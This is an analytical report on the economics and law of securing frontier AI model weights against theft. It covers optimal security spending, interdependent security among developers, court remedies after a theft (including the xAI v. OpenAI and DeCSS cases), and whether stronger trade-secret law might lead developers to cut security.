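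Supporters of the limited-loss view can also argue that copying has benefits. A rival that would have trained a similar model saves the cost of doing so, and competition can lower prices. But secret theft spreads less knowledge than open publication. A thief has good reason to hide the weights from other researchers, and Özcan and colleagues point out that people who have only the weights cannot reproduce a model from scratch.

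The best argument on this side may be that developers already have a lot to lose. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a study of the American financial industry, argues that companies would not spend so much on security if it were purely a public good. Large private stakes can be enough to motivate good protection when it is cheap. If a $5 million system would stop almost every thief, a developer with $1 billion at stake will buy it regardless of the harm to outsiders. Private stakes are less likely to be enough for the most demanding security levels, where each improvement is expensive.

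### How much an external loss can justify

A large external loss does not justify unlimited spending. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that a firm should spend at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the spending, under two broad sets of assumptions about how spending reduces the risk of a breach. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended the rule to many other cases, and Gordon and others added external losses to the model.

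The baseline example uses one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied. Without any security, the owner expects to lose 36% of $1,000 million, or $360 million a year, so the ceiling on security spending is about $132 million. If the loss to society is $4,000 million, the expected loss is $1,440 million and the ceiling rises to about $530 million. The best level of spending in that case was only $110 million, so the ceiling is not a target.

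The rule can fail when security improves only in large steps. If a $60 million system would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million, and anything cheaper would achieve nothing, then spending 60% of the expected loss is sensible. Weight security may sometimes work this way.

The rule also offers little guidance on ways to reduce risk other than spending on security. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, points out that Gordon and Loeb took the risk of a breach as given, whereas a company's decisions about how to use AI can change it. Choi writes about companies that adopt AI, but the point also applies to developers. A developer that kept its weights in fewer data centres would give thieves fewer places to attack, though it might lose some customers.

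### When one developer's security affects another's

The calculations so far have treated each developer separately, but a thief who wants a powerful model may be able to choose between several. Developers also share suppliers and face many of the same attackers. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways separate efforts can combine. A city's safety may depend on the total effort that goes into one wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

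| What safety depends on | Possible example among AI developers | What self-interested developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Pooled warnings about hacking groups | The one with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work, and the others free-ride |
| Weakest link | Several equally capable models, any of which would satisfy the thief | The one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all |
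| Best shot | A secure hardware design that everyone can use | One does the work, and the others free-ride |

Developers do too little in the total-effort and best-shot cases. But in the weakest-link case, Varian finds that identical developers can reach the level of security that is best for them as a group, however many there are. Nobody can free-ride, because one developer's neglect weakens security for everyone, including itself. This is only the best of several possible outcomes, though, since each developer will also match a low level of effort if the others choose it. Varian also considers only the developers, so their best joint level could still be too low for the public.

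Real developers have different amounts at stake. Suppose one would lose $1 billion from a theft and spends $50 million a year on security, while another would lose $250 million and spends $20 million. If their models are equally dangerous, a thief will probably target the second developer. The first developer's extra $30 million protects its own business but may do little for the public, who would benefit more if the second developer spent that money.

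Varian shows that making one party compensate another is not enough to solve a weakest-link problem, because safety requires effort from both and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any. A rule that makes a party pay only if it falls below a set standard of care can solve the problem.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains why one party's neglect can discourage another from investing in security. In its main example, an airline can screen the luggage it checks in, but not bags transferred from another airline. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline (both figures are deliberately unrealistic). An explosion costs $1,000 and screening costs $185.

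If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves $200 in expected losses, which is more than its $185 cost. If the other doesn't, screening saves only $180, because in some cases a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore does what it expects the other to do. Each pays $185 if both screen and expects to lose $280 if neither does, but when neither screens, neither can do better by screening alone.

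AI developers could be in a similar position if they rely on the same cloud provider or contractor. A developer may also have less reason to protect its lead if it expects a thief to take an equally good model from a rival. In the computer-network version of Kunreuther and Heal's model, one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same chances as before and four unprotected neighbours, protecting a machine is worth about $131, and the value approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. This version probably overstates the problem for frontier developers, which do not keep their weights on one shared network.

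Where both outcomes are possible, developers need coordination more than subsidies, because each will invest once it trusts the others to do so. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003) identifies conditions under which investment by some parties can tip the rest into investing. A large cloud customer might have this effect if it refused to share suppliers with careless developers.

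These models mostly suggest that developers spend too little. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows that underinvestment does not always follow. When an attacker chooses the target where an attack will do the most damage, one party's security pushes the attack towards the others, which gives everyone a reason to overinvest. Advertised Lojack similarly pushed some car thieves to other Mexican states. A developer might buy expensive protection mainly to be a harder target than its nearest rival, and its rival might do the same.

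But displacement is not always wasteful. If a thief gives up on the most capable model and steals one a year behind, the public may still be safer. If the thief settles for an open-weight model, the security has prevented the theft altogether.

### Sorting the controls

Some security spending is wasteful no matter how much a theft would cost. A developer gains almost nothing by adding another layer of protection to one copy of its weights if a contractor can easily download a second copy. Disrupting research to guard a model would also be pointless if anyone can download one that is at least as capable.

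Other controls are easy to justify. Multifactor authentication and strict limits on who can copy the weights are cheap compared with even a modest loss. Limits on outgoing data cost more, but they work against hackers, insiders and misbehaving models, and their benefit doesn't depend on diverting thieves to another target.

Controls that several developers can share are the most likely to serve the public, but also the least likely to get enough private funding. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked improved sharing of threat information and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They also rated hardware that protects weights while a model is running, and tamper-resistant modules for storing them, highly for importance. Neither ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that a good case for this hardware depends on large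 losses to people other than the developer, or on many developers using the same design.

The hardest controls to judge are those that protect the weights but substantially slow research, as many at SL4 and SL5 would. A simple test is to divide a control's yearly cost by the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, which gives the loss to society at which the control breaks even. In the earlier example, moving from SL3 to SL4 cost $300 million and reduced the chance by two percentage points, so the break-even loss is $15 billion.

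Developers could estimate the reduction by hiring the same team to attack their systems before and after they introduce the control. Society's loss is harder to estimate, but researchers could measure what a theft adds by comparing what people can do with a closed model, once its safeguards are removed, with what they can do with the best open model. Repeating the comparison every few months would also show how quickly open models catch up in the abilities that matter most for misuse.

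To measure displacement, developers would need to pool their records of attempted break-ins. One company's records can't show whether a fall in attempts means thieves have given up or are now attacking a competitor.

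## What a court can do after weights are stolen

Some thefts will succeed however well a developer guards its weights. The savings argument holds in those cases only if a court can remedy the loss. How much a court can do depends mainly on who has the file: an employee who has not yet passed it on, a rival company, someone who posts it online, or a foreign state.

### An employee caught early

A court can do the most while one identifiable person holds the only stolen copy. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer on its chatbot Grok, accusing him of copying confidential files to personal storage before leaving for OpenAI. According to CCN's *Elon Musk*, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of any trade secrets he had.

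A court order to delete stolen files works better for weights than for most secrets. An engineer who deletes the files describing a training technique still remembers the technique, but nobody can memorise billions of numbers, so an employee who deletes the only stolen copy of the weights no longer has them.

If the developer worries that the employee will hide the file on learning of the lawsuit, it can ask for a surprise seizure order, but a judge can grant one only against someone who actually has the secret. Neither a seizure order nor an injunction can prove that no second copy exists. Damages matter little at this stage, because the developer has lost little beyond the cost of its investigation.

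The best legal outcome also depends on the developer noticing the theft in time, which requires monitoring it has already paid for. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that monitoring systems can now raise an alarm, or cut off access, before a theft is complete (*AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, 2026).

### A rival that uses the weights

A domestic rival has offices, customers and money, so a court can order it to stop running the model, delete its copies and pay damages. But the owner must first connect the rival to the theft, which xAI failed to do when it sued OpenAI in September 2025.

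Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI that summer, and xAI alleged that Li and another engineer had taken source code. Judge Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that the employees used the stolen material in their new jobs. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that some states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects that argument and does not treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation.

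Lin allowed xAI to file a new complaint but refused it a six-month pause to look for evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she said xAI should have investigated before suing. The new complaint relied on one event, a recruiting presentation in which Li allegedly disclosed how xAI trained Grok 4.

On June 15 Lin dismissed that complaint too, this time without permission to amend. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) gives two grounds: xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li was revealing trade secrets, and OpenAI had at most received them passively, whereas the law requires a company to actively acquire a secret. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that a different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire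 about a candidate’s past work". In July xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees.

Passive receipt would be a weaker defence for a company with stolen weights than for one whose recruiters heard a secret without asking for it. To run a stolen frontier model, somebody has to load terabytes of files onto the company's computers. The company could still argue that the employee who loaded the files hid this from everyone else.

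Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI over hardware secrets, filed on July 10, 2026, has gone better for the owner so far. Apple alleges that a former engineer used a login flaw to download its files while working for OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing. At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to forbid OpenAI to use Apple's proprietary information. But he called Apple's request to inspect every device that might hold its secrets a "huge ask", according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), relaying Bloomberg.

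Three months is quick for a lawsuit, but at the fourfold yearly fall in training costs that Ord cites, the amount a thief saves by not training its own model shrinks by about 30% in that time. The rival would have had the model during the months when it was most valuable. It might also have learned things from the model that it would still know after deleting the file. Big Technology's *Apple’s lawsuit against OpenAI makes serious claims. Will they matter?* raises the same worry about Apple's designs, since a court can't easily undo what a competitor has already done with such knowledge.

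### Proving that a stolen file shaped a model

Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case before anyone had to prove what OpenAI had done with stolen files. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects the question of what a defendant did with stolen files to be among the most difficult in such cases. Even a model's developers often can't trace one of its abilities back to a particular piece of code or data.

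Courts have accepted indirect evidence of use in other software cases. The same analysis, republished by Mondaq, describes a 2019 case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former executive of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently so fast. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. In a case brought by the software company Autodesk, the telling detail was that the defendant's product had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

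How hard it would be to prove that a rival used stolen weights depends on what it did with them. If it ran the file unchanged, an expert with access to both models could compare their weights, which would not match if the models had been trained separately. Further training would alter the weights, but probably not enough to hide where they came from. If the rival used the stolen model to write training examples for a model of its own, the two sets of weights might have nothing recognisable in common. The owner would then need messages, computer logs or a witness. A sudden jump in the ability of the rival's model would be weaker evidence than it was for WeRide, because AI models improve quickly for many reasons.

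The owner may also need some evidence of use before a court allows discovery. Jones Day's *Global Trade Secret Update* (2026) describes a 2025 appeal that a machinery maker lost partly because its complaint did not make clear how the defendant had acquired, disclosed or used its secrets. A developer that can see only a rival's chatbot may have trouble providing enough detail to reach discovery.

### A publisher who posts the weights online

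Once the weights are public, they may no longer be a trade secret. In the best-known example, film companies scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers that agreed to keep them secret. In October 1999, a program that could unscramble the discs, DeCSS, appeared online. Its author was apparently Jon Johansen, who lived in Norway and had reverse engineered a licensed player even though its terms of use forbade it.

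The industry's lawyers sent 66 takedown letters in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. On December 27, 82 days after the first posting, the DVD Copy Control Association sued every operator it could identify. One was Andrew Bunner, who had reposted DeCSS for Linux users. By then the association had counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that carried the program or linked to it. The lawsuit prompted protesters to give out disks at the courthouse, print parts of the code on T-shirts and hold contests for new ways to distribute it.

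In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court reviewed a trial judge's order that the defendants stop posting a program. The judge had reasoned that without such an order, thieves would have an incentive to publish secrets as quickly and widely as possible. The Supreme Court held that the order did not violate free speech if trade-secret law justified it, and asked a lower court to check whether the law did.

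In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted DeCSS. By the time of the lawsuit, anyone who wanted the program could download it, so an order against disclosure had no secret left to protect. The court added that people do not become liable for repeating public information just because they know someone first obtained it improperly.

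The ruling still leaves owners some protection. A brief or obscure posting does not necessarily destroy the secret, so an injunction in the first hours or days may be worthwhile. The original thief can still owe damages after publication, and a rival that used the weights before they became public may have to give up its head start. But the Court of Appeal shared another judge's concern that an anonymous or "judgment proof" defendant (one who cannot pay) can destroy a secret and leave nobody to hold liable. It also pointed out that the usual defendant is a competitor that wants to keep the secret from everyone else, whereas Bunner's side wanted everyone to have it.

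The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model followed a similar course. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face.

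Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. The notice quoted by Vice alleged copyright infringement or unauthorised use and did not mention trade secrets. In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Josh Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

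Meta had already shared LLaMA with many outsiders before the weights leaked, so the leak is a poor guide to how a court would treat closely guarded weights. It is better evidence that large files can spread quickly. The biggest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Takedowns usually fail because people can make new copies from any copy that survives. If each copy had a 95% chance of removal, independently of the others, the chance of removing them all would be 60% with 10 copies and 8% with 50. The DVD industry's takedown letters worked on about 38% of the sites.

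### A foreign state that keeps the weights

A foreign intelligence service would probably not publish stolen weights, because it would want to keep them to itself. The weights would therefore remain a trade secret, and the developer could still sue any company within a court's jurisdiction that knowingly received them from that state. If the developer discovered the theft in time, a court might also order the seizure of a copy from a courier at the airport.

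A court can do very little against the foreign state itself. American law makes foreign governments immune from most lawsuits. Even a valid judgment is useless unless officers can enter the building where the file is, or the court can reach a bank that holds the defendant's money. The trial judge in the DVD case said that possible disobedience in other jurisdictions was no reason to refuse an order. That reasoning makes sense when some defendants live nearby, but not when the only stolen copy is on a foreign government's servers.

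Private hackers abroad can also be out of reach if their own courts will not enforce an American judgment. Defendants in the United States may have too little money to pay. An engineer with $5 million who causes a $1 billion loss can repay only 0.5% of it.

### Whose loss the judgment repays

Even damages paid in full go only to the developer, not to outsiders harmed by the stolen model. An injunction can protect outsiders too, if it stops the model's use before they are hurt.

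Suppose a rival runs a stolen model with weak safeguards for a year. Each month this costs the developer $10 million in profit and outsiders $100 million. The table compares what a court might do, in millions of dollars, leaving out legal fees and assuming that the rival obeys.

| Court's response | Developer's loss after payment | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 1,200 |
| Full damages, no injunction | 0 | 1,200 |
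| Injunction after three months, no damages | 30 | 300 |
| Injunction after three months and full damages | 0 | 300 |

The developer does equally well in the second and fourth rows, although outsiders lose $900 million more in the second. The developer alone decides whether to seek an injunction under trade-secret law, and it could agree to let the rival keep the weights for a fee. In practice most developers would want a quick injunction, because damages are uncertain and take years to collect. Outsiders can try to sue whoever attacked them, but may be unable to find the attacker.

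### Stopping the theft beforehand

Supporters of the savings argument can reply that remedies help mainly by deterring theft. An engineer tempted to copy the weights could lose their career, and executives who accept the weights could ruin their company. If the threat of a lawsuit stops them, neither the developer nor outsiders are harmed, so it doesn't matter that a court could never have repaired the damage.

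Legal penalties deter theft only if the thief expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose the ordinary award equals the rival's gain from the theft. A judge can at most triple it, so if damages were the only penalty, a rival with less than a one-in-three chance of having to pay would still expect to profit. The difficulty of proving use reduces that chance. Injunctions and criminal charges add to the threat, and an employee whose copying appears in an access log is much easier to pursue than a company that may have learned something from the file. *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (Courthouse News, 2026) reports that Judge Lin dismissed the claims against OpenAI but thought the evidence could point to theft by former xAI employees.

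The threat of a lawsuit does not stop everyone. xAI and Apple both accuse departing employees of taking files, and Berg (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* that OpenAI has accused a worker who went to Apple of the same thing. American owners filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to figures cited by Mondaq. The increase could reflect more theft or only more willingness to sue, and nobody can count the thefts that the law prevented.

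Early injunctions deal better with the problem of repair, because courts issued the orders against Li and against WeRide's competitor before any final judgment. They work when the owner notices the theft quickly, knows whom to sue and can still find every copy. The owner is unlikely to meet those conditions when the thief is a foreign spy or an anonymous publisher, who also has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

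## How stronger remedies could reduce security

Stronger legal remedies can lead a developer to spend less on security in two ways. The deterrence effect reduces the number of people who try to steal the weights. The compensation effect reduces the developer's loss from a theft, because a court awards the developer money. The two effects can shrink a security budget by the same amount, but deterrence can lower the number of thefts while compensation can raise it.

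### Repaying the owner and deterring the thief

In the baseline example, a theft costs the developer $1,000 million, and the yearly chance of theft is t × 10 / (10 + x) if the developer spends x million dollars a year on security. Without trade-secret law, t is 0.36. The developer then spends $50 million a year and faces a 6% yearly chance of theft.

Suppose courts repay 75% of the developer's loss, but this discourages no thieves. A theft now costs the developer only $250 million, so its best budget is:

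x = √(10 × 0.36 × 250) − 10 = 20

With $20 million of security, the chance of theft is 0.36 × 10 / 30, or 12%.

If the law instead deters three quarters of thieves and repays nothing, t falls to 0.09. The developer spends $20 million, as in the earlier calculation, but the chance of theft is only 3%. The table also shows what happens if the law both deters and repays. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

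| What the law does | Security spending | Chance of theft | Developer's expected loss after compensation | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 6% | 60 | 110 |
| Repays 75%, deters nobody | 20 | 12% | 30 | 50 |
| Deters 75%, repays nothing | 20 | 3% | 30 | 50 |
| Repays 75% and deters 75% | 5 | 6% | 15 | 20 |

The developer's total cost here is $50 million under either deterrence or compensation, so it has no reason to prefer deterrence. Outsiders strongly prefer deterrence, because compensation leaves them exposed to four times as many thefts. In the last row, the two effects cancel out, and theft is as common as it was without the law. With this formula, theft falls only if the law reduces attempts by a larger proportion than it reduces the developer's loss.

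Choi's model of companies that adopt AI has a breach formula of the same shape. In it, a breach also becomes twice as likely if the company's loss falls to a quarter of its original size, as long as the company still buys some security. This only weakly confirms the result, because Choi's result comes from a similar assumption.

Trade-secret law rarely compensates the owner without also deterring theft, because the thief, or the company that used the secret, pays the damages. The closest it comes might be when an employee copies the weights without thinking about getting caught, and the employee's new employer later has to pay. Insurance separates compensation from deterrence more cleanly, since it repays the owner without costing the thief anything.

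Compensation can also help catch thieves. *Optimal law enforcement when victims are rational players* (Garoupa, 2001) points out that victims who expect compensation have more reason to report a crime. Garoupa accepts that they will also take fewer precautions, but argues that this never outweighs the gains from detecting and catching more offenders. A developer that would otherwise keep a theft quiet might similarly report it if it expected damages. But reporting a theft by a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to lead to an arrest, so Garoupa's argument is weaker for those thefts.

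### Whether deterrence can backfire

In the baseline example, deterrence always reduces theft, even after the developer cuts its budget, but some economists of crime have found that it does not always do so. In Vásquez's model (*A Theory of Crime and Vigilance*, 2022), heavier penalties increase crime when potential victims spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose from theft. The penalties discourage some thieves, but they also make owners less watchful, so the remaining thieves succeed more often.

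The baseline developer does not meet this condition. It spends $50 million and expects to lose $60 million, and with this formula its expected loss is always $10 million more than its best budget. The hypothetical developer at the start of this report did meet the condition, because it paid $3 million for a security system that reduced its expected loss to $1 million. After legal protection arrived, it dropped the system, and the chance of theft rose from 1% to 2%. Vásquez's result concerns a population of owners and thieves, so it does not strictly cover either example, but his condition separates them correctly.

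The important difference between the two examples is how spending produces security. In the baseline example, each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before, so the developer cuts its least effective spending first. In the other, the developer can only keep or drop a whole system. Weight security may be closer to the second case, because a developer may get little protection until it has closed the last easy route to the weights.

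In *"Inferiority" Complex?*, Guha (2015) finds that more policing leads people to neglect their own security, but thieves become more likely to succeed only if policing is an "inferior input". Policing is inferior if someone who wanted more protection at the lowest cost would use less policing and more private security. Neglect of private security therefore does not by itself show that the law has made theft easier.

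Both results still suggest some caution about raising penalties. Vásquez concludes that a government may do better to subsidise vigilance. Hylton's *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution* (1996) finds that when the analysis includes victims' precautions, the best penalty for an intentional offence is lower than the victim's harm plus the state's cost of enforcement.

### When the law reaches only some thieves

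The neglect objection does not need total theft to rise if the thieves beyond the law's reach are the more dangerous ones.

Suppose rivals and insiders, whom the law can deter, account for 0.27 of t, and foreign states, whom it cannot, account for 0.09. Adding these figures ignores the small chance that both groups steal the weights in the same year. The same controls guard against both groups. Without the law, the developer spends $50 million on them, which cuts each group's annual chance of stealing the weights to a sixth, from 27% to 4.5% for rivals and insiders and from 9% to 1.5% for states.

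Now suppose the law deters every rival and insider. The only remaining risk is the 9% chance of theft by states, so the developer spends $20 million, which cuts that chance only to 3%. The total chance of theft has halved, from 6% to 3%, but the chance of theft by states has doubled, from 1.5% to 3%.

Assume that theft by a state also costs outsiders E million dollars, while theft by a rival or insider costs them nothing. The cost to society is then the developer's total cost plus the outsiders' expected loss:

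- Without the law: 110 + 0.015E
- With the law: 50 + 0.03E

The law saves the developer $60 million a year and costs outsiders an extra 0.015E, where E is the amount a state's theft would cost them. The saving and the extra cost are equal when E is $60 million / 0.015, or $4 billion, which is four times the developer's own loss. If E is higher than that, the law does more harm than good.

The harm comes entirely from the budget cut. If the developer kept spending $50 million after the law took effect, the cost to society would be 65 + 0.015E, which is $45 million less than without the law for any E. It would also be less than the cost with the smaller budget if E were above 1,000. This is a reason to combine the law with a minimum security rule rather than weaken it.

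### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that only states harm outsiders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights pose risks similar to those of openly released weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and their holders do not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. That could be true of an insider as well as a state. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could redistribute the model at scale without its safeguards, which an angry employee could do about as easily as a spy.

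If theft by a rival or insider harmed outsiders as much as theft by a state, the law would help at any value of E, because total theft falls by half. On these figures, the same is true as long as the average theft by a rival or insider does at least a third as much harm to outsiders as theft by a state. The example is therefore most convincing if the deterred thieves are mostly commercial rivals that would run the model with reasonable safeguards. According to Gekker and colleagues, theft by a state could wipe out years of a country's technological advantage, which is a reason to think such theft is worse.

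Stronger enforcement may also deter some employees from copying weights for a foreign intelligence service, which might close one of a state's easier routes to stealing them. But it would have to cut the states' share of t by three quarters, from 0.09 to 0.0225, to keep theft by states from rising above 1.5%.

If the law deters only half of the rivals and insiders, the developer cuts security spending by less. It spends $37 million, theft by states rises only to 1.9%, and the law does harm only if the external loss, E, is above about 6,300. Better enforcement against rivals therefore makes the law harmful at a lower external loss, unless something else keeps security up.

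The calculation also counts the developer's whole loss as a loss to society. If it subtracted a rival's gains from that loss, stopping rivals would be worth less, and the law would become harmful at a lower value of E.

Finally, the example assumes that every control works against both groups. If each control worked against only one group, the developer would spend $42 million against rivals and insiders and $20 million against states. If the law then removed the threat from rivals and insiders, the developer would save the $42 million and keep spending the $20 million. The chance of theft by a state would be 3% with or without the law.

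Real controls fall between these extremes. Strict limits on who can copy the weights work against both an employee and a spy who has taken over that employee's account. A completely isolated network mainly defends against states, so a developer would have no reason to abandon it just because courts had become better at punishing rivals. The developer might even rely more on such controls after cutting the shared ones. The danger is greatest for controls that developers buy mainly to stop insiders and rivals but that also force a state to use more of its skill.

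### Why developers might keep spending

A developer has no reason to cut security spending because of a remedy it doesn't expect to work. To recover its loss, it has to notice the theft, identify a defendant the courts can reach, win the case and collect the money. If each step has a 50% chance of success, it can expect to recover about 6% of the loss. In the baseline example, if the remedy deterred nobody, this would reduce the developer's security budget only from $50 million to $48 million and raise the chance of theft from 6% to 6.2%. Since recovery after a leak is unlikely, the prospect of compensation probably has little effect on security spending for weights. Most of any neglect would have to come from developers relying on the law to deter thieves.

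The exception is a developer that overrates the courts. Suppose it believes that the law has cut t to 0.09, but thieves know it has not, and t is still 0.36. The developer will spend $20 million on security and face a 12% chance of theft. Its total cost will be $140 million a year, $30 million more than if it had ignored the law. Thieves would need to be right only about their own chances of getting away with it, not about the law in general.

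A developer also has reason to spend on security to protect its reputation and keep its customers. If half of its $1,000 million loss came from damage that a court would not repay, such as lost customer trust, a 75% award on the other half would leave it with a loss of $625 million. It would then spend $37 million on security instead of $20 million, and the chance of theft would be 7.6% instead of 12%.

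A larger stake does not protect against the deterrence effect in the same way. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $4,000 million. It would spend $110 million on security without the law and $50 million with it, and theft by states would still double, from 0.75% to 1.5%. States would succeed half as often as before, both with and without the law, and the law would become harmful only if E were above 16,000, which is still four times the developer's own loss. A developer with more to lose will therefore be safer, but the law can still make it less safe than it would be without the law.

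Lichtman doubts that owners need much encouragement to protect themselves. Most landowners put up fences where they need them, and most drivers lock their cars, even though the law would let them sue or call the police instead. He writes, "No sense in hiring a lawyer when a simple fence will do." This is a good reason to expect developers to keep cheap controls such as multifactor authentication, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep expensive ones. In the baseline example, the developer keeps its first $20 million of security and gives up the next $30 million.

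Some precautions also depend on the authorities. Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues (2015) give the example of a home alarm connected to a police station, which is almost useless if the police don't respond. Access logs, too, are more useful with legal backing, so stronger remedies could shift a developer's spending from barriers to monitoring.

Stronger rights could also give the developer more to lose, because a secret that rivals cannot legally use may earn more and for longer. But the loss from a theft would have to quadruple, to $4,000 million, to keep spending at $50 million after t fell to 0.09. Trade-secret law is unlikely to raise the loss that much for a developer that earns most of its income by selling access to its model.

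### Taking more risks with the same budget

Security can get worse even if the developer spends no less on it. In *Guns and crime revisited*, Guha (2013) looks at several ways people protect themselves, including buying alarms and keeping less cash at home. Guha finds that more policing reduces private security spending where the two are close substitutes. Guha also finds that more policing or heavier penalties lead people to keep more cash on hand, so a thief who succeeds gets more.

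A developer with better legal protection might likewise store its weights in more data centres, give more researchers access or let large customers host copies. Choi's model has a similar effect, since a company that would lose less from a breach uses AI more widely. (He has in mind companies that reduce the damage through better internal controls, not through lawsuits.)

Suppose the law deters every rival and insider, and the developer responds by spreading its weights so widely that the states' share of t doubles to 0.18. Its best budget is then $32 million, but the chance of theft by a state is 4.2%, up from 3% when it spent $20 million and kept the weights in fewer places. The budget alone is therefore a misleading measure of how careful the developer is.

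Wider use of the weights is also a benefit of legal protection, because it speeds up research and makes sales easier. Whether that benefit justifies the added risk of theft depends on how much a theft would harm outsiders.

### A recent model of AI security

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) reaches a more favourable result for deterrence. In its model, a defender commits to a level of protection before an attacker decides how hard to look for a weakness. The defender can pay to find weaknesses first or to repair a breach more quickly. The attacker gives up if searching costs more than the likely gain.

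In their model, faster repair helps because it reduces how long the attacker benefits. Faster repair would do little about stolen weights, since the thief keeps the file. The closer comparison is therefore the version in which repair speed is fixed and the defender chooses only how quickly to find weaknesses. The table applies their formula to the costs they use. The defender's discovery rate is 1 before any extra spending.

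| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Defender's best discovery rate | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% |

As legal penalties raise the attacker's costs, the defender at first spends more on security, because each dollar buys more protection. Once the defender can deter the attacker completely, it spends less as those costs rise further, but still enough to deter every attack. The law and security spending are therefore complements until deterrence is complete, and substitutes after that.

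A second attacker beyond the law's reach would not necessarily change this. If the law raised one attacker's cost to 1 but left the other's at 0.6, the defender would still need a rate of 6.7 to deter the second attacker, and would still be willing to pay for it if both attackers would cause the same loss. A developer that already spends enough to deter the most determined thief can therefore cut little when the law deters the others.

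In the two-threat example, the developer's security makes states less likely to succeed but never deters them, so the developer reduces it as soon as the rivals are gone. This seems closer to the situation of a developer facing the most capable intelligence services, since some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder them. Majumdar and Chavan's model may be a better fit for criminal groups, which have to make a profit. Its figures are illustrative, and it covers attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious prompts, rather than legal penalties or the theft of weights.

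### What would show the effect in a real developer

Stronger remedies could lead a developer to spend less on security than it otherwise would, even while its security budget grows. A budget that grew by 50% in a year might have grown by 60% if the developer had expected less help from the courts. To detect this effect, researchers would need a legal change that affected some threats and not others, so they could compare different controls within the same company.

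The appeal in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI might provide one. If the Ninth Circuit made it easier to hold companies liable for secrets that new employees bring with them, developers would gain protection against domestic rivals but none against foreign states. Several measurements would then be useful:

- Spending on each control: the law is replacing precautions if developers slow their spending on controls against insiders and rivals, compared with controls that only matter against states.
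- Attempted thefts by employees: a fall would point to deterrence. If attempts stayed level while more of them succeeded, compensation would be the likelier explanation.
- Tests by outside teams: the harmful kind of neglect is present if a team that imitates a state's hackers finds it easier to reach the weights than before.
- The number of copies and of people with access: an increase would show developers taking more risks, even if their budgets had not changed.

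The comparison would have to leave out controls that developers also use to contain their own models, such as blocks on outgoing traffic.

The most direct evidence would be a company's own records of security proposals that it rejected. If executives rejected a control because they could rely on a lawsuit, that would be strong evidence that legal remedies had reduced security. If they cited slower research or a lack of staff, stronger remedies would probably have made little difference. Outsiders can currently see almost none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

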